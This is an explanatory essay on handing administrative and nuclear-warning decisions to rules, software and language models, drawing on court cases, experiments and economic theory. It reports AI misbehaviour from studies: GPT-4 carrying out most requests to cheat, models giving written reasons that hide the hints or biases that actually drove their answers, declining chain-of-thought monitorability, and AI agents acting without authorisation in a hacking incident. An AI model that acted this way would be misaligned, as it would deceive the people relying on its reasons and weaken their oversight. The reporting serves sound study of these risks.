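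One false alarm a year was a realistic figure at the time. In 1969 a White House analyst estimated that the new warning satellites might produce about that many, and the rest of his briefing was less optimistic. Half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false.

A second type of sensor makes alarms much more reliable if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the radars also give one false alarm a year, and every false alarm lasts ten minutes. A false satellite alarm and a false radar alarm overlap only if they start within ten minutes of each other. That is a twenty-minute window in a year of 525,600 minutes, so a double false alarm happens about once in 26,000 years. About 26 real attacks would occur over the same period, so an alarm from both sensors would be real about 96 per cent of the time. McDonnell Douglas reasoned this way when it claimed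 that the chance of two systems giving matching false alarms was "infinitesimal".

But the figure no longer holds if the two sensors share a weakness. Suppose one false alarm in every hundred starts in a computer that feeds both displays, so the same imaginary missiles appear on each. Double false alarms now come about once a century, or ten for every real attack, and an alarm on both displays is real only about one time in eleven. The exercise data in 1979 caused a failure of this kind. Errors that tend to affect several sources at once are called correlated errors. Telephoning the radar site helps guard against them, but adding more displays does not.

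The base rate also changes with events. If the chance of attack in a tense week were 1 in 50, a single satellite alarm that week would be about as likely to be real as false. An officer would be right to take it more seriously than in a quiet month, but even odds are a terrible basis for starting a nuclear war. Paul Nitze, a hawkish arms negotiator, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. No sensor can measure how tense a week is, so people still had to do that part of the calculation.

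### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a Californian, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asking the federal courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. A district court dismissed the case in July 1984. In the transcript of the Ninth Circuit appeal hearing, *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), three judges and two lawyers try to work out who would make the decision to launch.

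Johnson's complaint covered any procedures for launching nuclear missiles in peacetime in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that fighting had begun. His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that launching on a computer's warning would start a war without Congress, which alone can declare war under the Constitution. She also argued that the President, whom the Constitution makes commander in chief, would be handing his discretion to a computer. Brisson accepted that Congress could fix the first problem by approving the policy, but argued that it could not fix the second because the President had no right to give that power away.

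One of the judges restated the theory more forcefully than she had, saying that with such a capability the country could commit an act of war although "no human being will be involved in that decision". On this theory, by installing the system the President would already have decided, without Congress, to fight a nuclear war if the right signals ever arrived.

John Penrose, for the government, argued that launch on warning was a political question, meaning one the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President, whether or not it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He was not sure the judge had described Johnson's theory correctly, but he said that if Congress had to approve the system, it would do so by paying for it. The bench objected that funding a system did not amount to approving it. Penrose added that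 Johnson accepted the President's power to launch missiles without a declaration of war in some circumstances. He thought it absurd to read the Constitution as forbidding any system that could respond in time to a missile from a submarine near Washington, which might land in three minutes.

There was some sympathy for him among the judges. One comment was that the ability to respond would be a powerful deterrent, and another was that every machine is fallible, including cars.

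The judge's version of the theory describes a fully automatic system, but in the declassified record of American planning, officers assess the warning and the President decides. The court could not settle the matter because the government had not answered the complaint, and Brisson agreed at one point that the capability was still under development but insisted at another that it existed.

Still, the judge was right about timing, because a leader who sets up a response in advance makes much of the decision then, as the policy lawyer did in choosing the sixteen-hour limit for a benefit claim. If the President's role when a warning comes is to confirm within six minutes what the screens show, he may have made his most important choice years earlier, when he approved the plan. Brisson's second argument also doesn't require a fully automatic launch, only a President who cannot realistically refuse.

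Launch on warning remained in the American war plan despite Johnson's litigation against Weinberger. Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* lists a further decision in their dispute on 27 June 1988, with an opinion by Judge Beezer.

### When the warning comes with advice

If Petrov's alarm arrived today with a paragraph from a language model, the paragraph might explain that five missiles fit a limited strike on command centres, meant to paralyse the leadership before the main attack, and recommend immediate retaliation. Petrov would then have an explanation for the number that had looked absurd. The paragraph might equally say that five missiles make an unlikely first strike and that no radar has confirmed them. Either way, the model would have interpreted the alarm before Petrov did.

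The paragraph can also be mistaken for a second source. If the model was given only the satellite data, its agreement with the satellite adds no independent evidence, however well written the paragraph is. The model may well interpret the data better than a tired officer would, but in the calculation above, the probability rose from one in a thousand to 96 per cent because of a separate measurement.

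An undergraduate thesis tested how people respond to such advice. Its 113 participants faced five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. They learned the outcome after each of the first four crises. Some participants saw only the indicators. The others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military material, although the experimenter had written it. In the first four crises, the assessments were reliable for one group, while another group saw one serious failure, when the assessment raised the alarm in a low-risk case.

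In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people whose AI had always been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI advice and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail. The 113 people were split into three groups, so these percentages represent about eleven, three and four launches respectively.

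Everyone had the same time limit and the same indicators, so neither speed nor volume can explain the difference. The advice itself weakened the human check. A single bad experience seems to have restored that check, which suggests an easy way to train real operators.

These are small numbers from one test scenario. Most participants reported no significant expertise, and a survey cannot reproduce the fear of killing millions of people. The decision also differed from launch on warning, because participants were choosing whether to strike before North Korea had fired anything. They also had reason to give some weight to an adviser that had been right four times out of four. The most serious limitation is that nobody in the study received the same advice from a human. A general with a perfect record might have persuaded just as many people to launch, which would mean that participants were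 deferring to a trusted adviser and that the AI label made little difference.

The thesis also ran the crises on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten attempts in each condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice as a reason and instead described the indicators themselves as alarming. Both models are old, and ten attempts is very few. But an officer who read one of those five explanations would not have learned that the advice had apparently tipped the decision, and would have looked for the danger in harmless data.

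### AI in nuclear command today

Governments have been unusually willing to promise that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) found very little support anywhere for letting AI decide on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to maintain human control. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, 61 states supported a non-binding document with similar language. In its 2024 planning guidance, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use.

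The word "informing" extends the American promise back from the launch order to the warning. The promise does not specify how much the human has to do at the warning stage. An officer who approves a model's summary after a glance is in the loop, and so was every participant in the thesis experiment who launched.

Erskine and Miller expect AI to enter these decisions mainly through intelligence analysis and decision support, software that gives predictions or recommendations to the people who decide. They acknowledge that this forecast is speculative, though they base it on existing technology. Most attempts at international regulation have focused on battlefield weapons, and negotiators have rarely discussed limits on software that advises leaders about going to war. Leaders deliberate about war in secret, which makes this software easier for regulators to overlook. In a sign of wider attention,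 the UN General Assembly asked in December 2024 for views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General reported on the replies the following June.

There is a reasonable case for decision support. AI systems can go through far more data in a few minutes than a team of officers can, and some commentators think they could make the nuclear balance more stable. In the 1979 false alarm, for example, people needed about six minutes to establish that the screens and the sensors disagreed. Software that continually compared the two might do it in seconds. If the warning came only from ground radars and launching took seven minutes, people would have eight minutes for everything else, so saving five of them would be a large gain. Officers who see missiles on the screen can also easily forget how often similar alarms have turned out to be false, and the same software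 could remind them.

The first objection is that developers can test very little. There has never been a large nuclear attack for a system to learn from, so they would have to rely heavily on exercises and simulations, and the false attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 was itself exercise data. A long run of correct dismissals would show that the system handles ordinary false alarms, but it would be little evidence of how the system would handle an unusual one or a real attack. Erskine and Miller also worry that leaders will mistake fluent output for considered judgment and let the machine carry the responsibility. That worry applies even if the AI is good at its job, and in the thesis experiment the adviser with the clean record was the one that misled people.

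The risk depends largely on what the software is for. A program that looks for reasons to doubt an alarm gives the President time. If it wrongly casts doubt on a real attack, he can still retaliate with whatever weapons survive, including missiles on submarines. A program that recommends a launch uses up his time, because he has to evaluate its argument as well as the alarm, and nothing can undo a launch based on its mistake. Both programs count as decision support, and either one is compatible with a promise to keep a human in the loop.

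## What can a language model do that a procedure cannot?

Language models take instructions and answer in ordinary language, so an office can state a goal without working out the steps, then ask for reasons and dispute them, as people could always do with a human official but not with a form or a program. The same model could look for reasons to doubt an alarm or write the case for a launch, depending on its instructions, whereas a coded rule has only the purpose that programmers built into it.

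### Rules and standards

Lawyers would call the sixteen-hour limit a rule and the phrase "substantially limits" a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. Whoever writes a rule settles its content in advance, so people can look it up before they act. With a standard, an official or a judge settles much of the content when deciding how it applies to something that has already happened. For example, a speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard.

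A rule usually costs more to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the details first, but a standard costs more to apply, because someone has to think about each case. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a department spends £500,000 working out a detailed rule and £1 applying it to each claim. A standard costs £50,000 to draft, but applying it takes £40 of an official's time per claim. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than about 11,500 claims. If a language model can apply the standard for £2 a claim, the rule is cheaper only after 450,000 claims.

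Departments have relied on rules partly because it was expensive to have people judge each case. A language model can do this for less money, which gives departments a reason to return to standards. That could help the warehouse worker, whose irregular shifts fit badly with the sixteen-hour limit. Returning to standards also restores the discretion that coded rules removed, but the model now exercises it.

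Officials learn what "substantially limits" means from colleagues, supervisors and tribunal rulings. A model's reading comes largely from its training, and the engineers who trained it may never have heard of the benefit. The department can add written guidance, but the model has to interpret that too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had a panel of five AI interpreters apply 56 written rules, and notes that models can reach different results even on a clearly written rule, because they tend to default to different readings. A department that switched suppliers could therefore change its policy on back injuries without editing its guidance.

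Some models seem to use their discretion less than a human would. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that others had run on professional judges and law students. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The same was true of the students, whereas sympathy swayed the judges. Prompting the model to act more like a human judge made no difference. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), Posner described another test, on which state's law should govern a dispute. The models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner still asked whether anyone would want law students as judges, though a claimant whom officials tend to dislike might well want them.

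### Cases nobody foresaw

A coded residence rule would have excluded Bernt Balchen, the polar pilot, just as the officials did. A language model given his file could flag that he had spent his months abroad on an American expedition, even if the rule's drafters had never thought of Antarctica.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi warn that developers train language models to do well on average, which means accepting worse performance in rare situations in return for better performance in common ones. The model may give no sign that a case is rare, whereas a clerk usually knows when a claim is unlike any they have seen before.

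The best recent test of how models handle varied circumstances comes from criminal law. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 256 real cases from 18 countries and asked models to determine the charge, the outcome and the sentence from the evidence, the candidate statutes and some comparable precedents. On the 128 cases set aside for evaluation, GPT-5.6 chose exactly the charge the court had recorded in 89 per cent of cases, the right type of outcome in 97 per cent and the exact sentence in 85 per cent. More capable models have since succeeded it.

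For every case, lawyers also wrote two bad judgments, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances and another that argued from grounds the law did not support. Tu and colleagues then checked which of the three judgments each model's decision was closest to. For the four commercial models, it was a bad judgment 53 times in total, and 39 of those were the rigid one. For the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it was a bad judgment 185 times, and 125 of those were the unsupported one. An agency with confidential files may prefer an open-weight model because it can run the model on its own machines, but by these results it would get more errors, most of them decisions closest to the unsupported judgment.

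GPT-5.6 accounted for only eight of the 53, so its tendency is uncertain. The test also treats the court's decision as correct in every case. Its cases fall into 18 types of charge and come with comparable precedents, so the test is better evidence about unusual facts in a familiar kind of case than about a situation like Balchen's.

### Asking for a result

A manager can tell a language model to reduce overpayments without specifying a method. With Robodebt, somebody had to write down the averaging method, which gave lawyers something to object to.

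Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people become less honest when they can ask for a result without saying how to get it. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60 cents. One group reported the rolls themselves, and three groups had a simple program do it for them.

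| What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Trained the program on one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. In a second study, with 801 participants, people could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved in almost the same way.

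Carelessness can't fully explain the last figure. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of people set it to maximum profit, and random turning would have put only 14 per cent there.

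The dial was also not a language model. When 390 other people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. They asked a person to cheat about as often as they asked a machine. People apparently find it harder to request cheating in writing than to turn a dial. The danger therefore depends on how an office sets up the software, since a box marked "priority: savings" is much closer to the dial than a written instruction is.

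The larger difference was in how often human agents and GPT-4 carried out requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 human agents, who earned a bonus for following them. The human agents carried out 42 per cent of the requests for outright cheating, and GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In a second game, players reported income that was subject to a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross. The humans carried out 26 per cent of such requests in that game, and GPT-4 carried out 61 per cent.

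Each agent was carrying out the same kind of small task, so speed and volume do not explain the gap. An official who refuses a dishonest order is a safeguard, and replacing her with one of these models would have removed most of it. The models therefore differ in kind from a human subordinate, though not from a coded rule, which never refuses anything.

The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often, but the attempts to correct them still show what it means for software to follow its training instead of a text. The researchers tried a general reminder about honesty, a specific reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat prohibition on misreporting, placing each either in the operator's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six arrangements. In the die-roll game, three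 newer models went on cheating in most cases unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message. A ban in a statute applies wherever it appears on the page, but the effect of a ban on these models depended on its wording, its position and the model, and nobody could have worked out that effect from the text alone.

### Do the stated reasons explain the decision?

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and almost any model will justify an answer when asked. A reviewer in the benefits office would naturally treat this text as the explanation of the decision. Researchers have tested whether such text explains the answer by planting something that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

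*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments that added a hint, such as "the answer is C", to a question. Models usually chose C and argued for it, even when they would have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In one trigonometry problem, researchers examined the model's internal workings and found that it had started from the hinted answer and worked backwards to a number that would produce it.

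In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences on seven models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one feature of each application at a time. In one test, two versions of a loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the two versions got different decisions, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it rejected one version and as a concern outweighed by other strengths when it approved the other.

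A shift of 3.7 points is small, and most decisions did not change. But a reviewer reading the rejection would find a sensible paragraph about debt, and every number in it would match the file.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A reviewer could then trust the reasoning behind a long calculation of somebody's fortnightly income more than the reasoning behind a verdict that her back injury is not substantial. But this reassurance weakens as models need written reasoning less. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, quote OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that the written reasoning is a poorer guide to what the model will do. OpenAI also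 reported that the model can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

Human officials invent reasons too. Posner has pointed out that judges' published opinions have never fully matched how judges decide, and that models learn law from those opinions. Giving misleading reasons is therefore an old problem, and it may even be easier to detect in models. Arcuschin and colleagues could show a model each of 2,500 applications twice, with one sentence changed, whereas a loan officer would soon notice the repeats.

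### Objections and advocates

Claimants and reviewers can argue with a language model, but this is useful only if good arguments persuade it more than bad ones. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 model set-ups as judges. The cases were 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so either answer was defensible. Four models of varying skill, three of which also served as judges, wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. In each trial, the judge received the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates assigned at random.

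Since every advocate argued both sides about equally often, a judge that ignored advocacy would let each of them win half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far a judge departed from that even split. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m₁* and *m₂* of the trials, the judge's score is |*m₁* − *m₂*| / 2*n*. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, for example, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of zero means that the two advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means that one of them won every trial.

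All the judges could be persuaded. Across all pairings, the better advocate won an average of 58 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The best advocate beat the worst between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

Some openness to argument is desirable, since hearings would be pointless if no argument could move the tribunal. Sensitivity to the order in which the sides appear is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis swapped that order in the trials between the best and worst advocates. The winner changed in 11 per cent of trials for the steadiest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 58 per cent for a version of GPT-5 nano that did very little reasoning. That version had looked like the least persuadable judge of all, but apparently it resisted the better advocate because it could not tell the arguments apart.

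A further test resembled a reviewer raising an objection. The judge model first decided a case without hearing any argument, and then received an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11 to 18 per cent of trials when it saw only the argument, but in 55 to 66 per cent when the prompt also contained its earlier decision and presented the argument as a reply. GPT-5.1 changed its decision less often when it saw the earlier one, in 6 to 11 per cent of trials compared with 17 to 19 per cent. A model's change of decision after a reviewer objects is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the objection was right.

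Human judges also favour good lawyers, but Suttle and Lillis did not test them on the same cases. They asked two law graduates to compare arguments, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least convincing advocate, but neither graduate ranked its arguments last. So the models were probably responding to something in the arguments that lawyers do not value.

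The influence of wording on a decision matters more with software because anyone with access to the same model can test letters on it beforehand. A claimant could try fifty versions of her letter at home and send the one that succeeds, which she couldn't do with an official. A slower office would not stop her, because she doesn't need the office to run her tests.

### The six delegates compared

| Delegate | A case nobody foresaw | Reasons and objections | What an outsider can check |
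|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | The clerk applies it anyway or refers the case upwards | Only what the text contains | The text, and whether staff followed it |
| Committee | Members discuss it | Members argue with one another | Minutes and votes |
| Warning system | May report an attack that is not there | None | The sensors behind the screen |
| Coded rule | Processes it like any other | None | The code, or the result of a test case |
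| Human adviser | Uses judgment or asks for help | Gives reasons and defends them | Track record, interests, a second opinion |
| Language model | Interprets it, perhaps without signalling doubt | Gives reasons and may defend or drop them | Results over many altered test cases |

On the first two points, a language model is far more like a human adviser than like any other kind of software. They differ in the last column, because people judge an adviser partly by asking what she stands to gain, and that question has no obvious equivalent for a model.

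### Who makes the final decision in government?

In the uses of language models that governments have described openly, a person usually makes the final decision. *Wired* reported in April 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had put a college student in charge of using AI to rewrite regulations at the US housing department. Career staff reviewed the suggestions, and the department's lawyers were to approve the result. Staff had to justify any objection but could accept a suggestion without writing anything, so the software's proposal had become the default even though people made the decision.

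Surveys cited in Posner's lecture suggest that most American federal judges also use AI in some capacity. In the best-known example, from 2024, an appeals judge asked a model whether an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful and disclosed it in a written opinion, though the court decided the case on other grounds. The judge plainly made the decision, and the parties learned about the model because the judge chose to tell them.

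Farrell and Shalizi mention in their essay that the Pentagon's head of research and engineering wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defense strategy. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps instead of returning a single answer. Under this plan, an official would still make the decision. But the strategy is so broad that whoever decides what it implies for, for example, one radar contract is making policy, and an official who is short of time may leave that to the agent.

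### The case that nothing essential is new

Every difference on the list has a human precedent. Officials have always interpreted vague goals, improvised in odd cases and given reasons that were not their real ones. They follow their training as well as the rulebook, as Merton complained in 1940, and skilled advocates sway them. Nobody can look inside an official's mind to see why she refused a claim, and governments have relied on officials for centuries.

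Farrell and Shalizi offer a theory that fits this observation. They class AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. They build on Herbert Simon's argument that people need institutions because no individual can take in a complicated world. These institutions all work by discarding information. A price leaves out nearly everything about how the product was made, and a census category leaves out most of what is true of a person. On this view, a language model also loses information, because it is a compressed summary of an enormous body of human writing, and the useful questions are what it loses and who is harmed as a result.

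Their example is the nineteenth-century Chicago grain market. Dealers sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers could trade it without inspecting every load. Elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold it to them. The farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. The warehouse worker has a similar difficulty with her sixteen hours, and would have it with a model's reading of "substantially".

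The opposing view is that AI will become an agent in its own right and replace officials. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier also start from Simon in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of decision, to remove the human limits that made bureaucracy necessary. Farrell and Shalizi quote two possibilities from the paper. A single vast system might carry out all of an agency's tasks, or many separate agents might weigh each choice dispassionately and so make official decisions more predictable. Bullock and his co-authors accept that a state run in these ways could also become harder to understand and more dangerous to liberty.

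Farrell and Shalizi reply that this misunderstands what officials do. An American work programme in the 1930s had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. No common scale existed for comparing the two, so somebody had to make a political choice, and officials at every level make smaller ones like it. A more capable model would still have no correct answer to find. This is a good argument against the idea that AI could take the politics out of administration, but a weaker one against replacing officials with AI, because a government can hand a political choice to a model even if the choice has no correct answer.

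What models can do in late 2026 complicates both sides' arguments. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that present models or their near descendants will make bureaucratic trade-offs more reliably than groups of people do, and they cite research suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason. But on single legal decisions, at least, GPT-5.6 came closer to the real judgment than to either of the bad ones in 94 per cent of cases. Farrell and Shalizi also say that AI, like older institutions, has nothing that could reasonably be called intentions. Yet Davies and Bearman describe a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents doing things that nobody had authorised. Whether or not those agents had intentions, they acted in a way that an older administrative tool such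 as a census category cannot.

The same incident weakens the case that AI would carry out a leader's wishes more exactly than officials do. Models acting as judges can also change their rulings when the two sides swap places, which undermines the promise of dispassionate and predictable decisions, although this fault was much smaller in the stronger models. JusticeAxis tests one judgment at a time, with the relevant law supplied. Running an agency also requires noticing when the law no longer fits and persuading other departments to act, and a high score on criminal charges is little evidence that a model can do either.

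Farrell and Shalizi themselves say the new technology is worse than the old in one respect. Nobody fully understands how a language model condenses what it reads, so nobody can say which parts of a claimant's letter it has ignored, which makes the lost information especially hard to compensate for. A farmer in Chicago could at least get the list of grades. The warehouse worker could find out about the sixteen hours and ask a tribunal to look at her overtime. If a model has given too little weight to a sentence in her doctor's letter, its page of reasons may not mention that sentence, and she would have to guess which sentence to base her appeal on.

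## If human advisers have always persuaded, what does theory say about the danger?

A minister who approves a flood-defence programme has usually read a short briefing that sets out three options. Her officials wrote the briefing and chose the options and the figures for each. They have worked on floods for fifteen years, while she has been in the job for eight months. If they favour one option, they can put it between an unaffordable one and a useless one without telling her anything false. She will probably choose the middle option and think of it as her own decision.

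People who see nothing new in AI advice can point to this minister. Governments have always depended on advisers who know more than the person they advise, want slightly different things and argue well. On this view, if a language model writes the briefing, the habits ministers developed for dealing with clever officials ought to work on it too. Economists have studied such relationships for over forty years, and their models are useful here because they set out exactly what must be true of the adviser and the minister for the arrangement to work.

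### How a busy minister loses control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explained how someone can keep formal authority over a decision while losing real authority over the outcome. It draws on Max Weber's observation that officials have a great deal of control over the machinery of administration even though they own none of it. A minister can always overrule her officials. But if they know far more than she does and want roughly what she wants, their proposal will probably be better than an alternative she picks in ignorance, so she rightly approves it.

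In the model, a principal and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. She learns what they are worth with probability *E*, which depends on how much time she spends, and he learns it with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her favourite. If only he is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. In the simplest version, they have the same favourite with probability *α*, and she gains nothing from his if it differs from hers. If her favourite is worth *B*, her expected benefit, before counting the cost of her time, is

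*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose the official learns the facts 80 per cent of the time and shares the minister's preference in 70 per cent of cases. If the minister has time to learn the facts herself for half her decisions, she rubber-stamps 40 per cent of them, and 12 per cent go against her preference. If overload means she can do this for only a tenth, her formal authority is unchanged, but she rubber-stamps 72 per cent, and about 22 per cent go against her preference.

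This loss is a matter of degree, because a lighter workload would reverse it. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report and then have time only to approve it.

Delegating to an official also has a benefit, because he works harder at finding things out when he expects his recommendation to stand. A minister who checks everything gets less initiative from him, and some companies have loosened control partly for this reason. This benefit mostly disappears with a language model, because how thoroughly it reads a file depends on its training and settings, not on a promise that nobody will interfere.

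### What a biased adviser can credibly say

The minister could try to keep real authority by asking for facts and making up her own mind. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much she would learn from an adviser whose aims differ from hers, when he faces no direct penalty for what he says and she cannot check it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

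Suppose the right flood budget could be anything from zero to £1 billion, with every amount equally likely. Only the official knows the right figure. The minister's loss is the square of the amount by which her budget misses it, so a miss of £200 million is four times as bad as a miss of £100 million. The official wants £50 million more than the right figure, perhaps because his department would spend it, so his bias *b*, in billions of pounds, is 0.05. The minister knows about this bias.

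He cannot simply tell her the number. If she believed him, he would add £50 million. She would expect that and subtract it, so he would add more, and before long the figures would mean nothing. What he can do is be vague. Sobel and Crawford proved that the adviser always ends up dividing the range into intervals and reporting only which one the truth lies in. For this version of the model, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a graduate course at MIT, gives the rule for the boundaries between intervals:

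*θₙ₊₁* = 2*θₙ* − *θₙ₋₁* + 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which here is 0.2. Three such intervals that add up to 1 must have lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. Four will not fit, because even if the first had no length, the other three would add up to 1.2.

So the official can credibly say "small", "medium" or "large", and the minister responds by spending the midpoint of that interval, which is £67 million, £300 million or £733 million. Suppose the right figure one year is £467 million, on the border between medium and large. The official would like £517 million, and the medium and large budgets are each about £217 million away from that, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. If the right figure were lower, he would lose by exaggerating, because the budget for the next interval up would overshoot what he wants by more than the truthful answer would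 miss it.

Each interval of length *L* adds *L*³/12 to her average loss, for a total of about 0.016. If she ignored him and always spent £500 million, the loss would be 0.083. If she let him set the budget, he would overspend by £50 million every time, and the loss would be 0.05², or 0.0025. Her loss from taking his advice is more than six times her loss from letting him decide, because when she keeps the decision, she loses the detail he cannot credibly give her.

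Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, used this result to make a general case for delegation. A principal does better to hand control to a better-informed agent than to consult him, provided the conflict of interest between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also showed that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is awkward for anyone who relies on a reviewer to approve or reject a model's proposals, since it means the veto is useful mainly as insurance against an adviser whose interests are very different from the principal's.

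Later work identifies cases in which a reviewer does better to take advice than to delegate the decision. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision himself learns what serves his own purposes, whereas one who has to convince somebody else may look for information that is useful to them both. Deimen and Szalay find problems in which this happens and advice beats delegation. *Accept or Reject* studies yes-or-no decisions such as mortgages, where a loan officer who earns a reward for completed loans makes the proposal and the bank's underwriters decide. If the underwriters have information of their own, consulting the officer works better than handing him the decision. A benefits reviewer is in the underwriters' position if she can telephone the claimant's doctor, but not if all she has is the model's own summary.

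### An adviser whose motives are unknown

The minister has done well so far because she knew about the £50 million. Suppose instead that nineteen officials in twenty want £50 million extra, one in twenty is a zealot who wants £500 million extra, and she cannot tell which kind she has. Delegation now costs 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.015, six times as much as before. Advice also gets worse, because the zealot always says "large" and so makes the word less informative. Solving the model again with both kinds of official gives these average losses:

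| What the minister does | Bias known to be 0.05 | 5% chance that it is 0.5 | 20% chance that it is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the official decide | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.052 |
| Asks for advice and decides | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.039 |
| Decides alone | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the chance of a zealot is 5 per cent, delegation is still better than asking for advice, but its lead shrinks to about 60 per cent of the original. Advice becomes better once that chance passes roughly 11 per cent. *Communication breakdown*, by Rush, Smirnov and Wait, established more generally that when the expert's bias is uncertain, keeping control and asking for advice can be better than delegating, contrary to Dessein's result.

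Advice is safer than delegation because it limits what the zealot can do. In the 5 per cent case, the most he can get by talking is the budget for "large", now about £700 million, whereas he could spend £1.5 billion as the decision-maker. Even a minister who is wrongly certain that she has an ordinary official loses about 0.13 on average by listening to a zealot, half of what she would lose by letting him decide. She would still have done better to ignore him. Listening can leave a rational principal worse off on average only if she has the odds wrong.

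In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that the classic models, including Dessein's and Aghion and Tirole's, assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. They ask what would justify letting an agent make any decision that might arise, and arrive at a very demanding condition. After learning what the agent believes and wants, the principal would have to find that it shares her preference between any two courses of action.

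A limited job requires much less. One of their examples amounts to a forecaster who is far too cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance of rain when rain is certain and 40 per cent when there will be none. Its beliefs are badly wrong, but they do little harm if its job is to choose bets on rain. Someone with no idea of the weather can let it choose her bets and never expect to do worse than she would alone. She would still disagree with it about paying 90p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, because it would refuse the ticket even when rain was certain.

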